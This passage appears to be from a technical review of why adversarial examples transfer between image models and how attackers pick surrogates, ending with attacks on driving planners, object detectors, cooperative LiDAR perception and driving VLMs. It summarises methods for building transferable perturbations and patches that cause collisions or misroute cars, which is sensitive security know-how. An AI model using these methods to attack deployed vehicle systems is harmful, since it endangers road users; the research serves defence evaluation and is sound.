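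To test the link to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the stricter set, which they had built with a ResNet-50. Attacks built on a ResNet-50 most often fooled normally trained versions of the designs that had learned most from this set. This fits the idea that transfer depends on models learning the same fragile features, though five designs are a small sample.

### Objections to the mislabelled-image experiment

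In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several replies published in the journal *Distill*, Goh (2019) suspected that the alterations had added faint traces of visible features, from which a new classifier could learn. He trained a simple classifier using only features that small changes provably cannot reverse. It scored 23.5% on the version with random classes, so visible features explain at least part of that result. (Goh gives the total to be explained as 88%, but Ilyas and colleagues report 63.3% for CIFAR-10.) On the stricter version, his classifier scored 6.81%, which is below chance. The stricter version is therefore better evidence for fragile features, even though Ilyas and colleagues report a lower score for it.

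Wallace (2019) showed in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that a model can learn from wrong labels on unaltered images. He trained a network briefly, collected the 18,768 training images it misclassified, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these images scored 49.7% on the real test set. Wallace concluded that the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, and that altering the images is unnecessary.

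In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team accepted that the new model learns from the old one, but argued that it must learn useful features because it does well on real pictures. For instance, if the old model calls a horse on grass a frog because frog pictures are often green, its mistake passes on a real association between green and frogs. The reply is reasonable, but green backgrounds are visible, so Wallace's result shows that learning from a model's mistakes is not in itself evidence of fragile features. That evidence has to come from the stricter version of the experiment, where visible features point to the wrong answer.

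Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built attacks that fool one network and hardly any other. He altered pictures so that a chosen network gave a particular wrong answer while ten other networks of the same design kept giving the right one. He then tried the pictures on a newly trained network that had played no part in the search:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Success on the attacked network | Success on a new network |
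|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% |

Models can therefore have weaknesses of their own that do not come from shared features. The ten extra networks steer the attack away from gradient directions shared by networks of this design. When Nakkiran repeated the mislabelled-image experiment with these pictures, the new classifier learned the visible content along with the wrong labels and scored only 2.5% on the real test, compared with 23.7% for a classifier trained on pictures made with ordinary PGD.

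Nakkiran presented this as a limit on the theory, because an attack may exploit either a feature of the data or a bug in one model, depending on how the attacker searches. But it strengthens the theory as an explanation of transfer because, as Engstrom and colleagues pointed out, a new classifier also learned nothing useful from the attacks that did not transfer. They added that they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from features, or that the dataset alone determines which features a model learns.

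Nakkiran also gave an example of a vulnerability that does not come from fragile features in the data. He trained a network to tell almost entirely black images from almost entirely white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. A simple rule could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, but the network's decision boundary bent to fit the wrong labels, and a change of 0.01 was enough to fool it on almost every image. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) also proposes a cause inside the model: superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so that they interfere with one another. If that is right, transfer should depend on whether two networks arrange their features in similar ways.

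### What changes when the data, design or training aim differ

If transfer comes from fragile features in the data, attacks should still transfer between models trained on different images that contain the same patterns, and transfer less well as the two datasets diverge. The evidence mostly fits this prediction. In Szegedy and colleagues' first experiment, attacks transferred between networks trained on separate halves of a digit dataset. Demontis and colleagues found that strongly regularised surrogates worked about as well with a fifth of the training images. Jalwana and colleagues' surrogates trained on web data were less effective than those trained on the target's own dataset, though the data was not the only difference.

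A different design should matter to the extent that it leads a model to learn different features. The test with five designs supports this, as does the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, in which an attack built on a ResNet-50 fooled the similar VGG-16 far more often than the very different ViT. The gradient and boundary accounts are harder to test this way because they can't be used to predict transfer from a model's design alone. A researcher would first have to measure the gradients or boundaries of both models, and could instead test the attack directly.

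Whether data or design matters more can also depend on the attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) compared attacks transferred between models that detect faked images. Sharing a backbone (the main network inside a detector) mattered more for one attack, while sharing pretraining and training data mattered more for another. This may be because similar backbones respond to small changes in similar ways, while even different backbones trained on similar data may learn the same fragile cues. The study did not measure gradients or internal features, so this explanation is a conjecture. If it is right, no single score for the similarity of two models could predict transfer for every attack.

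The largest challenge to the features account concerns what models are trained to do. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether fragile features are useful to models that learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image or removing noise. Following a procedure from Ilyas and colleagues, they made one set of images that kept mainly the features an ordinary classifier uses, and another that kept mainly those an adversarially trained classifier uses. They trained models on each set and compared their accuracy with that of models trained the same way on the original images.

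On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, a classifier trained with labels reached 64.5% of its normal accuracy with the fragile features, while a diffusion model, which learns by removing noise, reached only 14.1%. With the robust features, they reached 88.0% and 86.1%. Li and colleagues also report that attacks hardly transferred between models trained with different aims. They conclude that fragile features are shortcuts specific to one way of training and do not capture anything real about the images.

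The two teams disagree partly about what makes a feature real. Ilyas and colleagues require only that it helps to predict the label, which fragile features do, while Li and colleagues require it to be useful under several training aims. Li and colleagues also took their fragile features from a classifier trained with labels, which may have favoured other models trained that way, though their robust features came from such a classifier too and carried over well. For transfer, both positions suggest that models trained on the same data can have different weaknesses if they were trained to do different things.

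Li and colleagues weakened a second piece of evidence for the features account. Ilyas and colleagues had found that ordinary training on the images with robust features produced a classifier that resisted attacks, which suggested that the data caused the vulnerability. Li and colleagues tested such a classifier under stronger attacks and found that it had only limited resistance, and that models with other training aims had hardly any. Training on these images did not remove the vulnerability, so the data is unlikely to be its only source.

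Awad and colleagues found that attacks made on adversarially trained surrogates transfer better than attacks made on ordinary surrogates, even though adversarial training should make a model rely less on fragile features. The features that two models share and an attack exploits may therefore include some that are fairly robust.

All of these accounts concern changes to a model's input. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) shows why changes to a model's internal activations are different. Two networks that give the same output for every input share every input attack, but they can represent the input differently internally, so an attack on one network's activations typically fails on the other.

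An attack's failure to transfer is also weak evidence that the target is secure. With the altered digits, the linear and quadratic classifiers each resisted attacks made for the other, but each was easy to fool with attacks made for it. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* similarly concludes that a low success rate may mean only that the attacker chose an unsuitable surrogate.

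## What makes a good surrogate

A good surrogate is a model on which an attack's success predicts its success on a target the attacker has not tested. An attacker often has many open models to choose from, and can measure how well an attack works on each of them but not on the target.

Developers have a similar problem when they train a model. They want it to do well on new examples but can only adjust it to the training set, and a model that fits the peculiarities of that set too closely does worse on anything new. This is called overfitting, and an attack can overfit its surrogate in the same way. If $\mathcal{T}$ is the range of models that the target might be, the attacker would like to solve

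$$\max_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{f_t\sim\mathcal{T}}\Big[L\big(f_t(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

but can compute the loss only on the surrogate $f_s$, and may raise it by exploiting weaknesses that no other model has. The attacker is also worse off than the developer in one respect. Developers usually draw their training and test examples from the same source, while surrogates are whatever models people happen to have published, and the target may be unlike any of them.

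Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, provide a measure of how much overfitting to the surrogate weakens an attack. They used a ResNet-50 surrogate to alter 5,000 photographs, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, and tested the results on nine other classifiers that had labelled all the originals correctly. After a plain iterative attack, the nine classifiers still labelled 87.8% correctly on average. A better-optimised attack with the same surrogate and pixel limit reduced this to 35.7%, so overfitting caused much of the first attack's weakness.

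The best surrogate also depends on the target. Li, Guo and colleagues built another strong attack on ResNet-50, a convolutional network. VGG-19, which is also convolutional, classified only 2.7% of the images correctly, but ViT classified 48.3% correctly. ViT is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and relates each patch to the others. When they built the attack on ViT instead, no target classified more than 37.2% correctly. ResNet-50 is therefore the better surrogate for a target like VGG-19, but ViT is better when the attacker knows nothing about the target.

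### Averaging over models and images

One way to reduce overfitting is to build the attack on several surrogates at once, known as an ensemble. With $M$ surrogates, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\delta}\;\sum_{m=1}^{M}\alpha_m\,L\big(f_m(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

where $\alpha_m$ is the weight given to surrogate $f_m$. A weakness found in only one surrogate raises only one term of the sum, so the attacker gains more from a change that misleads them all.

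Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, optimised a patch on two detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and tested it on a third, SSD. SSD's mean average precision, which reflects both how many objects a detector finds and how many of its detections are correct, was 32.1% with this patch and 37.5% with an older kind of patch built on YOLOv5 alone. It was 52.1% with a plain white patch, so the new patch's pattern lowered the score by about 20 points beyond the effect of covering part of the object.

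The 5-point gain over the older patch may not all come from the second surrogate, because the two methods differ in other ways. Zhu and colleagues also adjusted the weights $\alpha_m$ during optimisation, but removing this adjustment changed SSD's score by only 0.1 points. Their overall average of 28.3% includes the two detectors used as surrogates, so it overstates how well the patch transfers.

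An attacker with only one surrogate can vary the image instead. In expectation over transformation, the attacker averages the loss over random changes $\tau$, such as resizing, shifting or adding noise:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[L\big(f_s(\tau(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The attacker draws one or more random changes at each step and averages the gradients, so a pattern that fools the surrogate only when every pixel is exactly in place no longer helps. For a printed patch, the random changes can also imitate real viewing conditions.

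Momentum has a similar effect across the steps of the attack, because it gives less weight to a direction that helped at only one step. Other methods use a loss on intermediate features instead of the final answer, to disrupt the activations in a middle layer of the surrogate. The disruption should transfer if the middle layers of different models respond to similar patterns.

Li, Guo and colleagues compared these methods on ten surrogates, using one randomly changed copy of the image per step. The plain iterative attack left the targets with 91.6% accuracy, averaged over all ten surrogates. Combining momentum with several random image changes lowered this to 42.4%, and the three versions of momentum they tried differed by less than 0.1 points. Also mixing other pictures into the image weakened the attack, raising accuracy to 44.1%, perhaps because the copies no longer resembled ordinary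 photographs.

Li, Guo and colleagues found that the gains from intermediate features mostly disappeared in the combined attack. Adding NAA, one such method, to the plain attack reduced the targets' accuracy from 91.6% to 72.7%, but adding it to the combined attack made almost no difference (42.4% without NAA, 42.6% with it). FIA, another such method, weakened the combined attack, raising accuracy to 54.1%, while ILA++ improved it slightly, lowering accuracy to 41.5%. They also found that three methods with more elaborate explanations did no better than simple averaging over the same number of random copies.

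They chose the combined attack by testing it on the same models they report results for, which biases those results in its favour, but their main conclusions also held on 15 other targets. They used one surrogate at a time, so the comparison does not show how much an ensemble of surrogates would add.

In tests of targeted attacks, *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) found that refining an attack helped most when the original was weak. Refining a basic attack built on DenseNet-121 raised its success rate on VGG-16 from 11.3% to 50.3%, but stronger attacks gained less. A large improvement over a basic attack is therefore weak evidence that a method would help an attacker who already uses the best available attack.

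### Surrogates with a little robustness

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, changed the surrogate instead of the attack. They took versions of ResNet-50 with different amounts of adversarial training and used them to build targeted attacks on 1,000 photographs, with a budget of 16. The amount of training is the largest change the surrogate learned to resist, measured as a distance over the whole image:

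| Adversarial training of the surrogate | Success on VGG-16 | Success on ViT | Success on CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 78.8% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

A little adversarial training of the surrogate made attacks more successful against every target. More training reduced their success against VGG-16 and other convolutional networks, but continued to help against CLIP. Springer and colleagues suggest that an ordinary surrogate relies on fragile features that few other models share, while a very robust one does not use fragile features that ordinary targets rely on.

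In one experiment, researchers altered pictures so that the surrogate represented them internally like a different picture, and measured how similar the two pictures looked to the target. For VGG-16, the similarity (on a scale where 1 is identical) was 0.33 with an ordinary surrogate, 0.53 with a slightly robust one and 0.33 with a very robust one. A better attack method can still improve results with a slightly robust surrogate. With a slightly robust ResNet-50, the method in *Everywhere Attack* (2025) raised the targeted success rate on Swin, a vision transformer, from 23.2% to 41.6%.

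Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, explain the rise and fall by a trade-off between smoothness and gradient alignment. A model is smooth if its gradient changes little when the input changes. Near an image where the loss is at a minimum, the most an attacker can raise it by moving a distance $e$ is about

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le e}\;L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)-L\big(f(x),y\big)\;\approx\;\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma e^2$$

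where $\sigma$ is the steepest curvature of the loss. Adversarial training reduces this rise and so makes the model smoother. Zhang and colleagues found that the first small amounts of it brought most of the gain in smoothness, while the alignment with ordinary targets kept falling as the amount grew.

If smoothness is what helps, other ways of making a surrogate smooth should help too. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8, attacks built on an ordinary surrogate fooled a ResNet-50 target 79.9% of the time, and attacks built on an adversarially trained surrogate fooled it 87.8% of the time. The rate was 97.5% for a surrogate trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights where small shifts hardly change the loss. An attacker who can train a surrogate may therefore have better options than adversarial training.

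### When the target is robust too

Awad and colleagues tested robust surrogates against ordinary and robust targets. They adversarially trained 36 architectures, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, with perturbations of up to 2 on the 0-to-255 scale. They measured the models' resistance to attack with PGD and with momentum integrated gradients (MIG), which averages gradients over increasingly bright copies of the image and adds momentum. For the transfer test, they used MIG on 2,000 photographs with perturbations of up to 16. The surrogates were four small architectures and the targets were eight larger ones, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version.

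The table gives the targets' average accuracy. The figures without an attack are averages of those that Awad and colleagues list for each model:

| Surrogate | Target | Without attack | Under attack | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 78.3% | 32.9% | 45.4 |
| Adversarially trained | Ordinary | 78.3% | 26.6% | 51.7 |
| Ordinary | Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 48.1% | 16.2 |
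| Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 13.2% | 51.2 |

Awad and colleagues stress the 13.2% in the last row and conclude that robust models are especially vulnerable to attacks built on one another. But the robust targets were less accurate to begin with, and the robust surrogates reduced the accuracy of both kinds of target by about the same number of points. Adversarially training the surrogate increased the drop by 35 points for robust targets but only 6 for ordinary ones.

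Ordinary surrogates still worked better than robust ones against some similar models. Attacks built on an ordinary DenseNet-121 reduced DenseNet-201's accuracy to 8.5%, compared with 12.0% for attacks built on the robust version. The robust version worked better against the less similar ViT-Base, reducing its accuracy to 34.6%, compared with 53.1% for the ordinary version.

Part of the effect between robust models may come from similarities in their training rather than from their robustness. Awad and colleagues trained all the robust models themselves, using one recipe for convolutional networks and another for transformers, but took the ordinary models from a public collection.

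*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) tested nine attacks on 181 models, some of them adversarially trained or defended in other ways. Undefended surrogates worked better against undefended targets, and defended surrogates worked better against defended ones. On ImageNet, undefended surrogates raised the error of undefended targets by 33.2 points on average, while the best of three defended surrogates raised it by only 8.2. Against defended targets, the defended surrogates raised error by 3.4 to 4.4 points, compared with 1.7 for undefended surrogates.

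The disagreement may come from how robust the surrogates were. Awad and colleagues' surrogates were trained to resist only small changes, and the attacks were eight times larger than those changes. Fenaux and colleagues took their defended models from a collection that tests ImageNet models at a budget of 4, and used the same budget for their attacks. However, the least robust of their three defended surrogates did worse against ordinary targets than the other two, which doesn't fit this explanation.

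The best surrogate also depends on the attack. In Li, Guo and colleagues' comparison, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was a much better surrogate than an ordinary one for the plain attack, lowering the targets' accuracy to 47.5% rather than 87.8%. For the combined attack it was worse, lowering accuracy to 43.0% rather than 35.7%. Fenaux and colleagues found that the LGV attack worked well on ordinary targets even with their most robust surrogate, raising the error by 31.9 points. LGV first retrains the surrogate with large steps, which they suspect removes some of its robustness.

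Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that attacks transfer better from robust models to ordinary ones than from ordinary models to robust ones. This does not show which surrogate works best against an ordinary target, because ordinary targets are easier to fool. The evidence for using a robust surrogate is strongest when the target is also robust.

Publishing a robust model lets others check and use the defence, but it also gives attackers a better surrogate for other defended systems. On CIFAR-10, Fenaux and colleagues' best attack built on an ordinary surrogate raised the error of defended targets by 4.6 points, while their best attack built on a defended surrogate raised it by 17.2 points. Someone who can deploy a published robust model is still much better protected than someone who has only an ordinary one. No attack raised the defended targets' average error above 29.5%, while four raised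 that of ordinary targets above 95%. Awad and colleagues propose that developers also test how well attacks built on a robust model transfer to other models, which would tell them more about the risk before they release it.

### What an attacker can know about the target

Fenaux and colleagues calculated what it is worth to an attacker to know a single fact, whether the target is defended. For one attack on ImageNet, the target's error was:

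| Surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| Defended | 34.8% | 36.4% |

An attacker who knows that the target is defended uses a defended surrogate and causes an error rate of 36.4%. If the defender instead keeps the choice secret and deploys an undefended model about 22% of the time, the expected error rate is at most 36.1%, whichever surrogate the attacker uses. Fenaux and colleagues see this as evidence that transparency can conflict with security. But across nine attacks and two datasets, transparency never raised the expected error rate by much more than 1 percentage point, and in 7 of the 18 cases it didn't raise it at all.

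Knowing where the target came from could help the attacker much more. If a company deploys an open-weight model unchanged, the attacker can download it and have white-box access to the target. If the company instead further trains a published encoder (the part of a model that turns an input into internal features), the attacker can use the original encoder as a surrogate. How well this works should depend on how much the extra training changed the features, and the same question arises for driving models that share an encoder.

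Distillation can create a similar link. A developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". If the teacher is public, an attacker can use it as a surrogate for the student. In model extraction by query, the attacker trains the student, using the target as the teacher.

A surrogate can learn to give the same answers as its target without learning the same gradients, because agreement on the queried inputs does not determine how the outputs change between those inputs. Papernot and colleagues' attack on MetaMind partly addressed this by using the surrogate's gradients to choose new queries, and it worked even though the surrogate was not an accurate copy. Jalwana and colleagues, however, gained little from queries.

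### An accurate surrogate trained on different data

Li, Guo and colleagues use surrogates trained on the same data as the target, as is usual. In a harder case, the attacker correctly guesses the kind of architecture and trains an accurate surrogate, but on different data.

Zhang and colleagues used CIFAR-10 to test how a surrogate's training data affects the transfer of attacks. They kept the surrogate's architecture, a small ResNet, and changed its training images with CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another and mixes their labels to match. The target was a ResNet-50 trained on the ordinary images. With a moderate amount of CutMix, the success rate of untargeted attacks fell from 79.9% to 46.4%, and with a large amount it fell to 19.5%. The success rate of targeted attacks fell from 39.4% to 2.8%.

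Zhang and colleagues report that the kinds of altered data that produced the most accurate surrogates also produced the worst transfer, so an attacker could not have predicted the loss from the surrogate's accuracy. Success on the surrogate would not have helped predict it either, because the attack used in the study generally works on the model it is built on. They attribute the loss mainly to poorer gradient alignment with the target. Label smoothing, which trains a model to be less certain of its answers, made the surrogate smoother but still reduced the transfer success rate to about 50%.

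CutMix is only a stand-in for different data, and a severe one, since no camera produces such images. Jalwana and colleagues' surrogates, which were trained on data from the web, lost much less of their effect. Some changes to the images hardly matter; covering a small part of each training image left the success rate at 78.7%. How well a surrogate trained on different data works therefore depends on whether the data leads it to learn the features that the target uses.

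Li, Guo and colleagues' comparison includes three vision transformers, ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B, that have the same architecture but were trained differently. The combined attack reduced the other models' accuracy to similar levels, between 32.7% and 36.6%, whichever of the three was the surrogate. When a method designed for transformers was added, accuracy was 35.9% with ViT-B as the surrogate, 18.6% with DeiT-B and 24.7% with BEiT-B. Models with the same architecture can therefore be surrogates of quite different quality, and the attacker may not notice the difference until they change the attack.

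An attacker who can't query the target can estimate a surrogate's quality by using it to build attacks, then testing them on other open models that weren't used to build them. The estimate is useful only if those models resemble the target. If they all share the surrogate's training data and the target does not, the attacks may transfer well among them and still fail on the target.

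## Transfer between driving models

An attacker who wants to mislead a car's driving software will rarely have an exact copy of it, so they develop the attack on a surrogate model. The surrogate may differ from the target only in how it picks a path, with the same encoder, or it may share only the task. Tests on planners, detectors and driving VLMs show how well attacks transfer as the surrogate and target become less alike, but the studies measure the damage in ways that are hard to compare.

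### Planners from the same family

Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, attacked four planners that go directly from camera images to a path: DiffusionDrive and three members of the GTRS family, called GTRS-DP, GTRS-AUG and GTRS-Dense. Each planner starts from a fixed list of candidate paths, scores them using the camera images, and follows the one with the highest score. If $\ell_v(I)$ is the score of path $v$ for the image $I$, the planner chooses

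$$v^\star=\arg\max_v\;\ell_v(I)$$

The attacker needs a change $\delta$ that lifts some unsafe path $u$ above the planner's original choice:

$$\ell_u(I+\delta)>\ell_{v^\star}(I+\delta)$$

None of the four planners has a separate check that would reject an unsafe path after it is chosen. The choice jumps from one path to another, so it gives the attacker no gradient to follow. While building the attack, Bouzidi and colleagues therefore replaced the choice with a score-weighted average of all the candidate paths, and pushed this average forwards, sideways and towards abrupt braking.

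The attack was tested on NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded driving scenes that simulates the planned path and scores it from 0 to 1. The score is zero if the car causes a collision or leaves the road. With a noise budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, and noise computed separately for each scene, the attack lowered the planners' scores by 40% to 80%. The planners then caused collisions in 26% to 51% of scenes.

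For the transfer test, they used universal noise, a single pattern added to every frame. They optimised the pattern on one planner and applied it unchanged to the other three, which gives 12 pairs of surrogate and target. Half of these pairs are within the GTRS family, whose members have the same encoder design, crop and resize images in the same way, and use the same kind of module to turn camera features into a bird's-eye view of the scene. The table gives the average driving scores for noise built on two of them:

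| Noise built on | GTRS-DP | GTRS-AUG | GTRS-Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| GTRS-DP | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

Adversarial noise lost most of its effect even when transferred between closely related planners. Noise that reduced GTRS-DP's score almost to zero lowered the other two planners' scores by less than 0.1 each. Noise built on GTRS-AUG lowered that planner's score from 0.84 to 0.49 but GTRS-Dense's by only 0.02.

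Bouzidi and colleagues note that GTRS-AUG resisted transferred noise best and credit its training on altered images. However, its score still fell by 73% when they attacked it directly, computing the noise on GTRS-AUG itself for each scene.

The collision rates are all multiples of 1/79, so the test probably covered only 79 scenes. Noise from GTRS-DP raised collisions from 5 to 8 on GTRS-Dense and from 9 to 12 on GTRS-AUG. Noise from GTRS-Dense raised them from 4 to 9 on GTRS-DP.

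These small numbers matter for Bouzidi and colleagues' conclusion that attacks transfer slightly better from GTRS-DP to GTRS-Dense than the other way. They base it on the score, which fell by 0.086 with GTRS-DP as the surrogate and by 0.067 with GTRS-Dense. But attacks from GTRS-Dense caused more additional collisions (five instead of three) and kept a larger share of the noise's effect on the surrogate (about 23% instead of 11%).

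They attribute the difference to GTRS-DP's long decoding process, which refines a path over 100 steps and might lead the attacker to noise that disrupts features more broadly. However, they say that to save memory, they cut the process to 5 steps while optimising attacks. The evidence does not show that either planner is the better surrogate.

### Planners with different encoders

The other six pairs have DiffusionDrive as the surrogate or the target. Bouzidi and colleagues describe transfer in these pairs as near zero, but their table gives figures only for pairs within the GTRS family. The noise was strong enough to work on the planner it was built for. In a separate test, universal noise built on DiffusionDrive raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 0.9% to 34.7%.

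They attribute the failure to three differences between the families. DiffusionDrive uses a ResNet-34 encoder, while the GTRS planners use the larger VoVNet-99. DiffusionDrive works on images of 256 by 1,024 pixels, a quarter as many pixels as the 512 by 2,048 images GTRS uses, so resizing changes which details of the noise survive. The two families also turn features into paths in different ways.

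Every pair that includes DiffusionDrive has all three differences, so the experiment does not show which one matters most. The study's blurring tests offer a little evidence about resizing. If resizing were the main obstacle, blurring the image should also remove much of the attack. Blurring raised DiffusionDrive's score from 0.39 to 0.62 against noise built on it, compared with 0.93 without an attack. But it hardly helped the GTRS planners. GTRS-AUG's score, for example, rose only from 0.28 to 0.30. Blurring is not the same as resizing, but noise that survives one might also survive the other. GTRS noise therefore probably fails on DiffusionDrive for another reason as well.

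The encoder alone does not fully explain transfer either. Bouzidi and colleagues also tested an attack that changed each planner's encoder output as much as possible, without regard to the path. This lowered the GTRS planners' scores by 19% to 23%, compared with 40% to 80% for the main attack, and did not lower DiffusionDrive's score at all. A planner can evidently tolerate a large disturbance in its features if the disturbance does not favour an unsafe path. Noise that disrupts a shared encoder may therefore harm one planner but do little harm to another that uses the same features differently.

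The way a planner chooses its path could also hide partial transfer. Suppose the safe path leads an unsafe one by 1 point on the target, and the attack shifts the gap by 4 points on the surrogate. If a fifth of the effect transfers, the gap on the target shrinks by 0.8 points and the car follows the same path. If three tenths transfers, the gap shrinks by 1.2 points and the planner switches to the unsafe path. Near-zero damage therefore does not prove that the two planners have unrelated gradients, and a somewhat stronger attack could cause a sudden change of path.

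An attacker can also compensate for weak transfer by adjusting the attack as the target responds. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated a car with a screen on its back that drives about 12 metres ahead of the target and leads it away from its intended route. They prepared patches for five steering angles, from 18 degrees left to 18 degrees right. A rear-facing camera tracked the target, and the software switched patches whenever the target needed a different steering correction to follow the attacker's route.

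Sun and colleagues tested the attack on two models with very different designs. SimLingo is a VLM adapted to output a path, and TCP is a much smaller planner with a ResNet-34 encoder. The attack brought each model to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes, which Sun and colleagues take as evidence of strong transfer. However, they list these success rates by the model attacked, not by the model used to build the patches. Building separate patches for each model could give the same result without any transfer.

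The experiment shows how feedback can make up for unreliable patches. After a switch, the target's steering changed in the intended direction 71% to 84% of the time, depending on the model and the number of intersections on the route, compared with about 50% by chance. When the target did not respond as intended, the attacker could correct it with another patch. An attacker with such feedback might therefore succeed even with patches that lose much of their effect on the target. The attacker could still make the patches on a surrogate without querying the target, but would have to observe the target during the attack.

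### Detectors and shared LiDAR features

Transfer between object detectors is easier to interpret because the models do the same job and have comparable outputs. Zhu and colleagues built a patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN that also worked on SSD, so some of its effect did not depend on a particular design. However, they used two surrogates, while the noise in *Off the Rails* came from one planner at a time.

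Using several surrogates also helped in a study of LiDAR detectors. In cooperative perception, cars share sensor information so that each can account for objects it cannot see itself. They may send intermediate features instead of raw measurements, and the receiving car merges these with its own features before it detects objects. *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when one car deliberately alters the features it sends.

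Lin and colleagues' attack mostly preserves agreement in areas that the receiving car can see well. Where that car has little evidence of its own, the attack suppresses real objects and adds false ones. They found that attacks built on a single model transferred poorly, particularly to a different kind of detector. They then built the attack on several surrogates at once, combining the areas that each surrogate identified as suitable and optimising a single change on all of them.

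They tested six models, which pair two LiDAR detectors (PointPillars and SECOND) with three methods of merging features from different cars. Each model was the target in turn, with the other five as surrogates. The table gives average precision on simulated data, on a scale from 0 to 1, counting a detection as correct if the ratio of the boxes' overlap to their combined area is at least 0.3:

| Target | No attack | Attack built on the target | Attack built on the other five |
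|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars with AttFusion | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| PointPillars with V2VNet | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| PointPillars with F-Cooper | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| SECOND with AttFusion | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| SECOND with V2VNet | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| SECOND with F-Cooper | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.60 |

The transferred attack lowered precision by 0.18 to 0.38. Ignoring the malicious car would have lowered it by at most 0.04, so the altered features did much more harm than losing one car's input would have. The attack had a smaller effect on recordings from real vehicles, where precision for PointPillars with V2VNet fell from 0.57 to 0.46.

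The drops depended more on how the target merges features than on its detector. They were 0.18 and 0.19 with AttFusion, 0.25 and 0.20 with V2VNet, and 0.37 and 0.38 with F-Cooper. The transferred attack had 68% to 77% of the direct attack's effect on the PointPillars models but only 23% to 49% on the SECOND models. The ratios are lower for SECOND because the direct attack was much stronger on those models, so they don't show that SECOND is safer against an outsider.

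Two of each target's five surrogates shared its detector design, so the table does not show whether the attack transfers to a design that none of the surrogates used. Lin and colleagues tested that separately, using three surrogates at a time and two existing defences. The attack still worked without a shared design, but less well. Precision fell by an average of 0.11 and 0.16 under the two defences when all three surrogates used the other design, and by 0.19 and 0.22 when the surrogates included both designs.

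This fits the suggestion by Bouzidi and colleagues that building noise on several planners at once would help it transfer between planner families. But the comparison is limited because the malicious car inserts its changes directly into features that the target is designed to accept, so they do not have to pass through an unfamiliar image encoder. The car also takes part in the data exchange, unlike someone who places a poster at the roadside.

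The attack in the table is also too slow for moving traffic, taking about 5 seconds to prepare each message on the simulated data. A faster version looks up stored changes and takes about 50 milliseconds, but its effect was less consistent, with drops ranging from 0.07 to 0.38. It also uses the features that the receiving car shares. In one test, when the malicious car had only its own observations and the cars' relative positions, the drop shrank from 0.30 to 0.09.

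### Why transfer looks so strong in driving VLMs

In their transfer matrix, Fernandez and colleagues reported transfer rates (TR) of 0.73 to 0.91 between three driving VLMs in the crosswalk scenario. Transfer between planner families was near zero, which suggests that VLMs share far more weaknesses than planners do, although part of the difference comes from how the two studies count success.

Bouzidi and colleagues count an attack as successful if it lowers the driving score at all. Under this rule, the noise built on GTRS-DP and GTRS-Dense had an ASR of 100% on the other GTRS planners, even where the score fell by only 0.03. It also had an ASR of 100% on its own surrogate, so its TR is 1, higher than any published for the VLMs. If we calculate the TR from the fall in score instead, the TR from GTRS-DP to GTRS-Dense is 0.11. For this pair, the choice of measure changes the TR by more than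 the gap between the planners and the VLMs.

Random patches had an attack success rate (ASR) of 42% to 55% against the planners on the full set of driving logs, although they left the average driving score almost unchanged. A transferred attack could therefore have an ASR of around 50% without any real effect. The VLM study counted successes more strictly but reported no random-patch control. We also cannot convert its results into driving scores, because it measured only recommendations.

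A shared vision encoder is another possible explanation. Developers often build driving VLMs on pretrained image encoders. SimLingo, for example, uses the encoder from InternVL2, a general-purpose VLM. If two VLMs start from the same encoder, or from encoders trained on similar images, a patch that misleads one may well mislead the other. The GTRS planners share an encoder design but lost less than 0.1 of their score, which suggests that a shared design is not enough to cause serious harm. However, encoders with the same design can have different weights, and encoders that start from the same trained weights may be much more alike. Testing this explanation would require comparing VLMs that share a trained encoder with VLMs that do not.

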